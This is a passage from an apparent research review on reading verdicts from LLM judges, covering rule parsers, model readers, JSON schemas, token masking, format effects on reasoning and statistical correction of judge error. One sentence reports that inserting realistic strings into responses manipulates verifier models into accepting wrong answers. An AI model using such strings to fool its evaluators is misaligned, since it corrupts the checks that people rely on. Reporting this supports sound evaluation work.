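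The difference between reading a verdict and judging an answer matters because models make many more errors when they judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, cites a model that produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Most such models lean towards accepting answers, though one in the review wrongly accepted only 2.0% and rejected 39.2% of correct responses. Adding realistic strings to a response can also manipulate these models, and produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% in judges based on Llama models and at most 23% in those based on Qwen and Gemma. A second model that starts judging the answer instead of only reading the verdict could introduce errors at rates like these, whereas *LogicSkills* found one or two in a hundred.

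### The same outputs, read again

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) provide the most direct test of whether model readers only read the verdict, in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They asked 68 models to find security flaws in code, then compared how a rule and several model readers read the same outputs. These outputs come from models being tested rather than from judges, but each is itself a verdict, with a written analysis and a choice between two labels, so it resembles a judge's opinion much more closely than a maths solution does.

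Their test uses pairs of functions, one with a vulnerability and the other the same function after its developers fixed it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the first and clears the second, and its pair score is the share of pairs it gets right. The prompt requires a first line that is exactly "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. The rule takes the first such line after any visible reasoning. Each model answered three times for each function in 1,000 pairs, and the majority verdict counted.

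Three open models then each read all of these outputs, roughly 408,000 texts. They were instructed to report, as true or false in a JSON field, whether the analysis concludes that the function contains an exploitable vulnerability, and to judge "only what the analysis concludes, not the code".

| Reader | Median agreement with the verdict line | Range across models | Median change in pair score | Range across models |
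|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 63% to 100% | +0.001 | −0.03 to +0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.8% | 66% to 100% | +0.001 | −0.11 to +0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 63% to 100% | +0.001 | 0.00 to +0.17 |

Cichoń and Dmitruk also had three commercial models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) read one answer per function from the seven tested models they accessed through an API. The three models' readings matched the verdict line on 99.2% to 100% of texts and changed pair scores by −0.016 to +0.034. The largest change was for DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes gave its verdict late in its answer, where the rule missed it.

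For most tested models, then, the readers followed the instruction. They matched the verdict line 99.9% of the time, which would be very unlikely if they were judging the code themselves, since the tested models disagree widely on this task.

### When a reader leans one way

The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which lowered the pair scores of the Qwen3.6 models, the strongest open models under the rule, by 0.06 to 0.11. The other two readers lowered them by at most 0.03. Under gpt-oss-120b's readings, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.111 to 0.064, and GLM-4.7-Flash fell by more than half, from 0.132 to 0.057. In nearly all of its disagreements, gpt-oss-120b recorded "vulnerable" when the verdict line was "not vulnerable".

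The second model disagreed with Qwen3.6-27B's verdict line on 728 texts, about 12% of the total, and 450 of those concerned the repaired function. Going by Qwen's published outcome rates, about 65% of its "not vulnerable" verdicts were on repaired functions. Flipping such verdicts at random would therefore produce much the same split, so the split alone doesn't show that the second model had particular trouble with repaired code. The flips do damage because the test scores functions in pairs, and flipping the verdict on a repaired function turns a correct pair into one with both functions flagged.

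The lean has two plausible explanations. An analysis that clears a function often discusses possible weaknesses first, and the reader may have mistaken that discussion for the conclusion. Or the reader may have judged the weaknesses to be real and replaced the tested model's verdict with its own, which is what critics of model readers fear. The wording of the instruction doesn't explain the lean, since asking about an "exploitable" vulnerability should, if anything, have produced fewer positive readings. The true-or-false replies don't show which explanation is right. Requiring a quotation, as MedVision does, would help, because a reader that had mistaken a passing remark for the verdict would have to quote that remark.

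Whatever the cause, the other two readers mostly avoided the problem when given the same texts and instruction. An evaluator who had picked gpt-oss-120b without comparing it with anything would have had no warning.

### Two verdicts in one text

The largest changes come from one tested model, a version of gpt-oss-20b that was "abliterated", meaning its makers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. It wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, so its pair score under the rule was 0.006. The three open readers agreed with its verdict line on only 63% to 66% of texts, and their readings raised its score to between 0.16 and 0.18. That would put it level with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.177 under the rule.

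Here the text contains one verdict in the required line, which the rule scores, and another in the analysis, which the readers score. Neither score can be called a misreading until evaluators decide which verdict counts, and they rarely decide in advance. A developer whose software acts on the verdict line would want that line scored, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model can recognise flaws might prefer the analysis.

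The higher score is weak evidence that the analysis contains real skill, however. Consider a model that flags every function at random with probability *p*, whether or not it has a flaw. It gets a pair right when it happens to flag the first function and clear the second, so

expected pair score = p(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.65, close to the rate at which the readers recorded "vulnerable" for this model, random labels would score about 0.23, above the readers' 0.16 to 0.18. A better measure is the share of correct pairs minus the share with both verdicts reversed, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score. Random labels would score zero on average. Evaluators who compare readers on paired tests should compute the net score from each reader's labels, because a noisy reader can raise the plain pair score of a model that flags everything.

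The same conflict can arise when a judge describes an answer's faults for three paragraphs and then writes "Verdict: CORRECT". A rule and a model reader could assign different labels to that output, and either label would be defensible.

### Verdicts from texts without one

The rule found no readable verdict line in about 5,200 of the outputs (1.3% of the total). A model reader should be most useful on these. The open readers recorded "vulnerable" for 44% to 57% of them, "not vulnerable" for 43% to 55%, and no answer for only 0.2% to 0.3%.

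Some of those answers can't have come from the text, because Grok 4.3 recorded "not vulnerable" for 86 empty outputs. The instruction probably led to this, since it allowed only true or false. Strictly, "false" is defensible, because an empty output contains no conclusion that the function is vulnerable. But the pipeline stores it as a claim that the function is safe. If the tested model had flagged the vulnerable function and returned nothing for the repaired one, the pipeline would score the pair as correct.

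Agreement between readers does little to protect against misread verdicts, because readers that share a default will agree even on an empty text. On the outputs of the seven API models, the open and commercial readers agreed on 21 or 22 of the 22 texts without a verdict line. PaperBench's `valid_score` flag and MedVision's "no answer stated" category let the reader report that there is nothing to read. An evaluator can also filter out empty outputs before they reach the reader, which takes one line of code.

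Formatting caused some of the missing verdict lines, and in those cases the benefit of using a second model as a reader is less clear than it appears from the numbers. Ministral-3-8B often wrote `Verdict: **vulnerable**`, and the parsing rule failed on 14.1% of functions because of the asterisks. Changing the pattern to allow asterisks, without adding a second model, left only 0.5% unparsed and raised Ministral's pair score from 0.083 to 0.114.

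VulnLLM-R-7B, a model trained for security work, wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable" for 27% of functions, the format it had learned in training. Its pair score was 0.12 with model readers and 0.07 under the rule. The phrase is regular enough that one more pattern should catch it, though Cichoń and Dmitruk treat a model as the only way to read these outputs. The case for a model reader is stronger for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which left out the verdict line in 19% of its answers. Its score was 0.10 under the rule and between 0.16 and 0.20 with model readers, depending on which model read the answers.

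### Text that the model never finished

A verdict line can also be missing because the tested model reached its output limit. GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the value in the released settings of PrimeVul, an earlier benchmark. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. For DeepSeek-R1, the line was missing from 11.0% of answers at 4,096 tokens and 0.6% at 32,768. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the 32,768-token limit in 10% of its answers.

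Reasoning models write their reasoning before the answer, even when the prompt asks for the verdict first, so a short output limit can cut them off before they reach the verdict. A second model can only guess the verdict from an unfinished analysis, so raising the limit is the better remedy.

On 90 pairs, GPT-5.2 scored 0.067 with the short limit and 0.089 with the long one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to +0.067, so the experiment is too small to show whether the limit affected scores.

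Cichoń and Dmitruk also obtained verdicts without reading them from text. They asked six open models whether each function contained a vulnerability and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The vulnerable function got the higher probability of "yes" in 45% to 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The written verdicts, scored the same way, reached 50% to 57%. Errors in reading the verdicts therefore don't explain these models' low scores. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly, but it relied on code that repairs tend to add and did little better than chance when the repair removed code.

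### Why the median hides the exceptions

The choice of reader didn't matter for most of the 68 models, and the median change was +0.001. Each model produced about 6,000 texts. At 99.9% agreement, a reader's label differs from the verdict line on about six of them, which can change at most six of the 1,000 pairs. With Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B as readers, agreement was that high for at least half the models, so disagreements could move those models' scores by at most about 0.006. The median reflects these models and doesn't depend on how far the others' scores moved.

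The same reasoning doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, which at its median agreement of 96.8% departs from the line on about 190 texts per model. Its median change is small partly because its errors can cancel. Let *C* be the share of pairs a model gets right, *B* the share in which it clears both functions, and *f* the share of "not vulnerable" verdicts that the reader flips. If the flips are independent,

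new pair score = (1 − f)(C + fB)

Flips break some correct pairs, but they also turn some pairs with both functions cleared into correct ones. Suppose a reader flips 10% of the verdicts that clear a function, and let *C* be the share of correct pairs and *B* the share with both functions cleared. A model with *C* = 0.10 and *B* = 0.30 then rises to 0.117, while a better model with *C* = 0.25 and *B* = 0.05 falls to about 0.23, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.11. GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7-Flash each cleared both functions in only about 5% of pairs, so the flips could correct few of their pairs, and their scores fell sharply.

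Someone who wants the average performance of 68 models can ignore how the verdicts were read, but the exceptions matter to someone choosing between two of those models. The 61 self-hosted models score between 0.00 and 0.27 under the rule, so a change of 0.17 covers more than half of that range. The choice of metric can matter even more. Replacing the pair score with F1 over individual functions raised the reported number by a median of 0.44 on the same outputs.

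Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend keeping the required verdict line and the fixed rule, and publishing both the score and how often a model reader disagrees with that line. The second model would then flag texts that need attention without changing the score. The disagreement rate would be near zero for most of their models but about 35% for the abliterated gpt-oss-20b, high enough that a person should read some of the analyses before anyone relies on either score.

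## Restricting what the judge may output

Rules and model readers both extract the verdict from text that the judge has written in its own way. A third approach is to restrict what the judge may write. The evaluator defines the verdict's fields and the values each may take, the judge fills them in, and a few lines of code look up the value. This leaves much less to interpret, so the evaluator does not have to anticipate the judge's phrasing or use a second model that might judge the case again.

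Restricting the judge's output can work at scale. In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues had the judge return a three-field JSON record for every answer, then re-parsed all 486,620 replies. The records were valid for 100.0% of multiple-choice replies and 99.99% of open-ended ones. Fewer than 0.01% of replies needed a more tolerant parser, and every verdict it recovered was either CORRECT or INCORRECT.

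Other judges follow such requests less closely. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that judges with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, criticises software that only prompts a model to give its final answer through a designated tool, because the model can ignore the prompt. To prevent that, the software has to intervene while the judge is writing.

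### How a schema rules out tokens

Suppose the evaluator declares this structure, or schema:

`{"explanation": any text, "verdict": "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT"}`

The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. A language model writes one token at a time, using the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary. Before each choice, the software finds which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. At the start, the model can write only an opening brace. Inside the explanation, it can write almost anything. After `"verdict":` and a quotation mark, it can only begin one of the two labels.

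Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

p′(next token) ∝ p(next token) × 1[token is valid]

where *p* is the model's own probability, *p′* is the probability after masking, and the last term is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. Suppose a judge reaches the verdict field with probabilities of 45% for CORRECT, 30% for INCORRECT and 25% for UNCLEAR. The software removes UNCLEAR and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The judge can no longer abstain, and the stored record doesn't show that it might have. An evaluator who wants to know about abstentions has to include UNCLEAR among the permitted values.

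Masking also checks only whether the next token is allowed, which can distort the choice between labels. Suppose a schema permits only CORRECT and INCORRECT, and without it the judge would write INCOMPLETE with a probability of 50%, CORRECT with 30% and INCORRECT with 20%. If the vocabulary splits INCOMPLETE and INCORRECT after IN, the first token is IN with a probability of 70% and CORRECT with 30%, and the schema allows both. After IN, the software blocks COMPLETE, so the model has to finish the word as INCORRECT. The judge therefore returns INCORRECT 70% of the time, although CORRECT was the more probable of the two permitted labels without the schema.

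Lee and colleagues describe methods that correct this distortion by considering whole texts. The correction is only approximate because the exact calculation is intractable. A simpler remedy for verdicts is to use single-token labels, such as A and B.

*ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only part of the standard schema language, and that accuracy can fall when a schema is large and deeply nested. A two-field verdict should avoid both problems, but a judge that fills in a long rubric in one reply might run into them.

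### Tool calls and label probabilities

Many services let a model call a tool, which means requesting a function and supplying its arguments in a declared format. An evaluator can collect verdicts this way by declaring a function whose arguments are the verdict and requiring the judge to call it. The function doesn't need to do anything. Ayyagari (2026) used this method with Claude judges and a function named `submit_pairwise_verdict` in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study of whether judges repeat their verdicts on identical inputs.

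A model forced to call a tool tends to start the call at once, which can cut its reasoning short. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on solving 100 hard competition maths problems, not on judging answers. The model solved 60% when it could reason in free text and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function. Its replies shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When the call was optional, accuracy recovered to 57%, but the model made the call only 8 times in 100. Ayyagari's function reduces this risk by including a parameter for the explanation.

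The evaluator can also skip the written verdict and read the probabilities of the label tokens directly. If the prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, the score is

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Comparing the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible verdict, such as "yes" and "no", leaves no text to misread and shows how strongly the judge favors one verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk used this method when they tested models on security flaws. The judge has no room to reason unless it writes an opinion first, and the method requires a service that reveals token probabilities.

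The formula can also hide that the judge was about to write something other than "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 2% and "no" has 1%, the score is 0.67, although 97% of the probability lies on other tokens. Storing the sum of the two probabilities alongside the score would reveal this. For ratings, the evaluator can average the possible values, weighting each by its probability. This can go wrong on a scale from 1 to 10, because some models split numbers into digits. "10" then starts with the same token as "1", so a judge about to give the highest rating looks as if it is about to give the lowest. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

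### A verifier trained to return a label

Developers can train a model specifically to return a label instead of constraining a general one. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of small models that receive a question, a reference answer and a tested model's response, and label the response correct, incorrect or invalid. Such a verifier acts as both judge and reader, so most of its mistakes will come from misjudging the response rather than misreading a verdict.

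To find useful training cases, Liu and colleagues collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models on 15 datasets. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes labelled each response without reasoning, and a symbolic checker also voted on some of the mathematics. The researchers discarded responses as too easy if all the voters agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest using several prompts, and the responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data. Human annotators labelled the remainder, and most of the valuable cases went into a test set called VerifierBench. This filter also discards any response that all the voters mislabelled in the same way, so errors that these models share may be missing from both the training data and the test set.

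Liu and colleagues then added training examples aimed at known weaknesses. They used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite correct formulas in up to three equivalent forms, so that the verifier would learn to accept those forms. Experts also reviewed 5,000 labelled samples and sorted the errors into more than 20 kinds, which the team used to build further examples. One known error is accepting an equivalent expression when the question asked for a simplified one.

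The "invalid" label, which applies to about 7% of the test set, covers faulty questions and responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. The verifier uses it to classify the question or the tested model's response, not to abstain. The test set leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, so its results can't show whether the verifier could replace a judge that compares two essays.

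### Explanation before verdict

The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right. Compare two versions of the schema:

`{"explanation": ..., "verdict": ...}`

`{"verdict": ..., "explanation": ...}`

Suppose the tested model says that the Suez Canal opened in 1896. A judge using the first version can write that the reference is 1869 and that two digits are swapped, then use that observation to choose its verdict. A judge using the second version chooses its verdict first, so its explanation can only justify that choice.

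*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case from tests of models' answers. One task was to join the last letters of four names, which is easier to do step by step than at a glance. In JSON mode, a setting that ensures valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response. It averaged 1.8% on the task, compared with 56.7% in free text.

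*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an AI-drafted clinical note leaves out something from the consultation. One of its prompts tells the judge to list the important facts and check each one, but asks for a JSON record that begins with the score. Without a reasoning budget, the judge could not make that list before scoring. It ranked notes with an omission below the complete versions of the same notes 54.6% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing gives 50%. When the judge could reason before writing the record, the figure was 66.9%.

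Fox and colleagues kept the field order fixed in this comparison and changed the reasoning budget and output limit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. Extra reasoning also made little difference to another prompt, which they had written by hand. Still, field order matters less when a judge reasons before its visible reply. If its reasoning is switched off, the judge needs the explanation field to come first.

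### Unreadable verdicts with and without a schema

Ayyagari directly compares free-text and schema-constrained verdicts. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged two models' answers to 80 prompts, ten times in each order, for a total of 1,600 comparisons per judge. Each judge was told to answer A, B or tie, and a program searched its free-text reply for the verdict. The program failed on about 24% of Gemini's replies and almost none of Claude's. With a schema that put the explanation before the verdict, Gemini's failure rate fell to about 0%.

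The 24% failure rate is unusually high, even for this judge. The verdict was due at the end of the reply, and the unreadable replies reached the 4,096-token limit first. Explanations of this kind normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the extra length to runaway text, in which the model repeats itself until something stops it, and attributes the runaway text to the study's low reasoning budget. To save time and money, the study gave Gemini 128 tokens for reasoning, the minimum it accepts. Ayyagari expects a standard budget would have prevented most of the failures.

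It's also unclear why the schema helped, since a model that repeats itself inside the explanation field would still hit the limit and leave an incomplete record. Ayyagari suggests that the constraint also steers the model away from repetition, but the study did not test this. A free-text run with a normal reasoning budget would have shown how much of the improvement an evaluator could get without a schema.

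The main study used schemas or forced tool calls for all four judges, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every completed combination of judge and benchmark. The largest gap was 94 missing verdicts out of 50,000, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari's pipeline also stopped automatically if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run failed to parse. Any evaluator can add that safeguard, whatever method they use to read the verdicts.

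### Numbered verdicts

A judge that gives many verdicts in one reply can skip one. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, one model extracts about 39 facts from a consultation transcript, and the judge decides whether the clinical note contains each fact. If the judge returned a plain list with only 38 verdicts, every verdict after the gap would be matched to the wrong fact.

Fox and colleagues therefore number the facts and have the judge return each verdict under its number. With four facts, a reply might be `{"1": "present", "2": "absent", "4": "present"}`, which shows that the verdict on fact 3 is missing. The program asks the judge once more for any missing verdicts. If some are still missing, it records a parsing failure for the whole note, so it never calculates a percentage from an unknown total.

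When Fox and colleagues tested the simpler version of the pipeline on 198 notes held back from development, it collected 7,762 verdicts and never needed the retry. Numbering makes a dropped verdict visible, but if the judge swapped its verdicts on facts 12 and 13, the record would still look complete. Having the judge repeat a few words of each fact next to its number would help catch this.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

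The main objection to restricting a judge's output is that a model may reason less well when it has to keep to a format. Tam and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2024. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, and averaged the results over nine variants of each prompt. They compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt, JSON mode, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

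| Tested model | Task | Free text | JSON on request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | School maths | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Medical diagnosis | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | School maths | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Medical diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
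| Llama 3 8B | School maths | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Medical diagnosis | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON often made performance much worse on the reasoning tasks, but it helped all three models with diagnosis, where the model picks one of 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces selection errors. A verdict is also a choice from a short list, so the diagnosis results may be the better guide for a judge that only has to compare an answer with a reference. Working out whether a proof holds is more like the maths task.

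Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable output was not the main cause of the losses. Their argument is convincing for Llama 3 8B on last letters, where only 0.15% of the JSON failed to parse. It is much less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku on school maths, where the score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% in JSON, and 60.1% of the JSON was unreadable. If the model had solved the problems just as well and lost only the unreadable answers, it would have scored about 34.5%. Parsing failures could therefore explain around 52 of the 63 points it lost.

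Their later test of GPT-4o-mini also weakens the objection. On school maths, the model scored 91.7% with a full schema enforced and 94.6% in free text. On last letters, it scored 86.1% with the schema and 83.1% in free text.

### How each side read the free-text answers

In November 2024, .txt (also written dottxt) published the best-known reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company develops software for structured generation, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. A worked example in another prompt used two names, although every question had four.

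The two sides also extracted answers from free-text responses differently. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, which they called a "perfect text parser". They chose it because, of the cheap models they tried, it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.86. GPT-4 Turbo had matched human readers on 293 of 300 responses. These results are good evidence that Haiku extracted answers well, but they don't show that it was perfect.

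Kurt parsed one set of Llama's recorded free-text answers to the last-letters task in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict regular expression, which missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with a set of more flexible expressions. The choice of parser therefore moved the free-text score by enough to change the comparison with JSON. Kurt wrote the flexible expressions after looking at what the strict one had missed in the same data, so the 61% doesn't show that rules would beat Haiku on new answers.

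Tam and colleagues' maths data also show that scores depend on how answers are extracted. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 25.8% in free text when a fixed pattern extracted its answers and 69.3% when Haiku did. Gemma 2 9B, which kept to the expected wording, scored 82.5% with the pattern and 86.0% with Haiku.

Kurt then reran Llama 3 8B with better prompts. With a corrected example, the strict and flexible patterns gave 65% and 66% on the free-text answers. Constraining the output to the same prose format gave 68%. A JSON prompt gave 73% without constrained output and 77% with it. In these runs the model wrote its reasoning before its answer.

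The reruns show that most of the original loss on the last-letters task came from the prompts and field order, and that requiring a format need not hurt performance much. They don't establish Kurt's conclusion that structured generation improves performance. The test has 150 questions, so the 4-point gain from constraining the JSON amounts to about six questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

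### What later experiments found

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models with four formats, comparing the same prompt with and without token masking to enforce the format. Among the six open models, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, showed no average drop when asked for a format without enforcement. On competition maths, rule-based scoring missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup and exaggerated the drop from formatting, so Lee and colleagues used a model judge for that test instead.

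Verma concluded that the damage comes mainly from enforcement, which appears to contradict Lee and colleagues. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both tested Qwen3-8B, and Lee and colleagues' JSON results imply an extra loss of about 4 points from enforcement on that model. Verma's conclusion depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. An evaluator who plans to enforce a schema on an open judge should therefore test that judge with and without enforcement.

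Fan found much larger losses in some newer models, using a long JSON template that asked for the known values, the approach, verified steps and the answer. On hard competition problems, the template did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's score but cut Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when given an equally detailed request for ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. On school maths, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

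Haiku lost points largely because it ran out of tokens before it reached the answer. Fan still reports no parsing failures, probably because the program took the last number in the text when it could not read the JSON, and so would have counted an unfinished solution as a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit, which suggests that the format itself can interfere with weaker models' reasoning.

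Snorkel AI's *Parsing isn’t neutral* (2025) describes the data company's test on graph problems, which again involved reading tested models' answers, not judges' verdicts. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 did worse when they had to answer in strict JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were barely affected. Snorkel used a model to read answers for its published benchmark. The pattern fits Fan's, but it adds little weight because it comes from a company's informal comparison on its own benchmark.

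Fewer studies have tested decisions and judgements directly, but their results are more reassuring. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that must decide cases by rules. The stories shifted decisions by −0.8 points when the models replied in free text and by −0.5 points under a JSON schema, with uncertainty of about 3.5 points either way. The program that read the replies found a decision in all of the free-text ones but only 96% of the JSON ones, so a schema doesn't always make decisions easier to extract.

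Fox and colleagues found that a judge with a more restricted output performed much better. A judge that gave each clinical note a single score ranked notes with omissions below their intact versions 57.0% of the time. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63.4%. A judge that had to mark each fact on a similar list as present or absent reached 78.6%, with no reasoning budget. The gain came from splitting one vague question into many precise ones, and the restricted format made the judge answer each one.

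### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the judge can reason first and format afterwards. Fan tested this by having models reason freely and then, after a separator, restate the solution in JSON in the same reply. The figures are percentages of hard maths problems solved.

| Tested model | Free text | JSON throughout | Free reasoning, then JSON |
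|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

The delay recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of their open models' losses by moving the formatting into a second call. On writing tasks in LaTeX, a typesetting format, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when it wrote directly in the format and 0.5 when it reformatted a finished text. But a second call can also increase the loss. SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, lost 6.5 points when it reasoned and then wrote in LaTeX in one call, and 12.9 when it reformatted in a second call.

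A judge that writes freely and leaves the formatting to a second call is a stacked judge, even if the same model makes both calls. The second call brings back the risks of having a model read the judge's output. Putting the reasoning and the formatted verdict in one reply avoids the extra call, but the verdict can still contradict the reasoning.

In Kurt's prose experiment, the grammar allowed up to 250 characters of almost free text, then a fixed phrase, then exactly four letters. A judge's grammar could be similarly loose, with a much higher character limit and strict rules only for the verdict line. The judge would reason in ordinary prose without having to write JSON, and a simple rule could read the result.

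### Valid fields with wrong contents

A schema controls only the form of a verdict. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. In a smaller test with three models, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

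Even with the schema enforced, only between 81% and 96% of the outputs in that test had the required form, and GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 87% to 81% with enforcement. *ClaimDB* describes constrained decoding as guaranteeing a valid response, but this holds only if the service enforces the whole schema and the model finishes before reaching its output limit. Evaluators should therefore still count parsing failures when they use a structured mode.

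A record can also be valid but empty, like the JSON described in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support*. A schema that requires a verdict and lists the permitted values prevents this, but it may replace a visibly missing verdict with a guess. *ClaimDB* points out that a model forced to choose among three labels should be right about a third of the time without understanding the claim. With two equally common labels, guessing gets half of the verdicts right.

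Adding a label for doubtful cases helps only if the judge uses it. Fox and colleagues tried a version of their pipeline in which the judge could mark a fact as fully present, partly present or absent. In a small trial without a reasoning budget, the judge returned 147 "full" verdicts, 3 "absent" and no "partial" ones. When they gave it a reasoning budget, it began to use "partial". All of the earlier replies had been valid, so only a count of the labels showed that "partial" had gone unused.

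## Measuring the whole chain's error and correcting the score

Counting labels can show that a judge never uses one of its options, but not how many of the other labels are wrong. To learn that, evaluators need people to label some of the same answers. Supporters of the fourth view expect every judge and every reader to make mistakes, so they measure how often the stored label differs from the human one and correct the score accordingly.

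The comparison uses the stored label, so it measures the combined error of the judge and the reader. The evaluator doesn't have to know which of them caused a wrong 0, but does have to decide first how to treat answers with no label. Rogan and Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### The expected score and its correction

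Let θ be the tested model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that people would call correct. Let *q1* be the judge's sensitivity (how often it accepts correct answers) and *q0* its specificity (how often it rejects incorrect ones). Assume for now that the reader makes no mistakes. The reported score *p* then has two parts, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts:

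p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For the earlier example judge, with *q1* at 0.9 and *q0* at 0.7, *J* is 0.6, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the reported score by 6 points. With this judge, a true score of 70% becomes a reported score of 72%, and the formula corrects 0.72 to 0.42/0.6, or 70%.

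### Adding the reader

A reader has error rates of its own. Let *r1* be the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that the reader records as correct, and *r0* the share of "incorrect" verdicts that it records as incorrect. Suppose that its errors depend only on the verdict. A truly correct answer can then end up with a "correct" label in two ways: the judge accepts it and the reader gets this right, or the judge rejects it and the reader gets this wrong. The chain's sensitivity is therefore

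q1r1 + (1 − q1)(1 − r0)

and the chance that a truly incorrect answer gets a "correct" label is

(1 − q0)r1 + q0(1 − r0)

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the chain's *J*, which factors neatly:

J of the chain = (q1 + q0 − 1)(r1 + r0 − 1)

The chain's value is the judge's value multiplied by the reader's. With *r1* at 0.95 and *r0* at 0.99, the reader's value is 0.94 and the chain's is 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.564. Most of the loss here comes from the judge, and even a perfect reader would raise the chain's value only to 0.6.

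| True accuracy | Reported with perfect reading | Reported with this reader |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| 70% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 80.0% |

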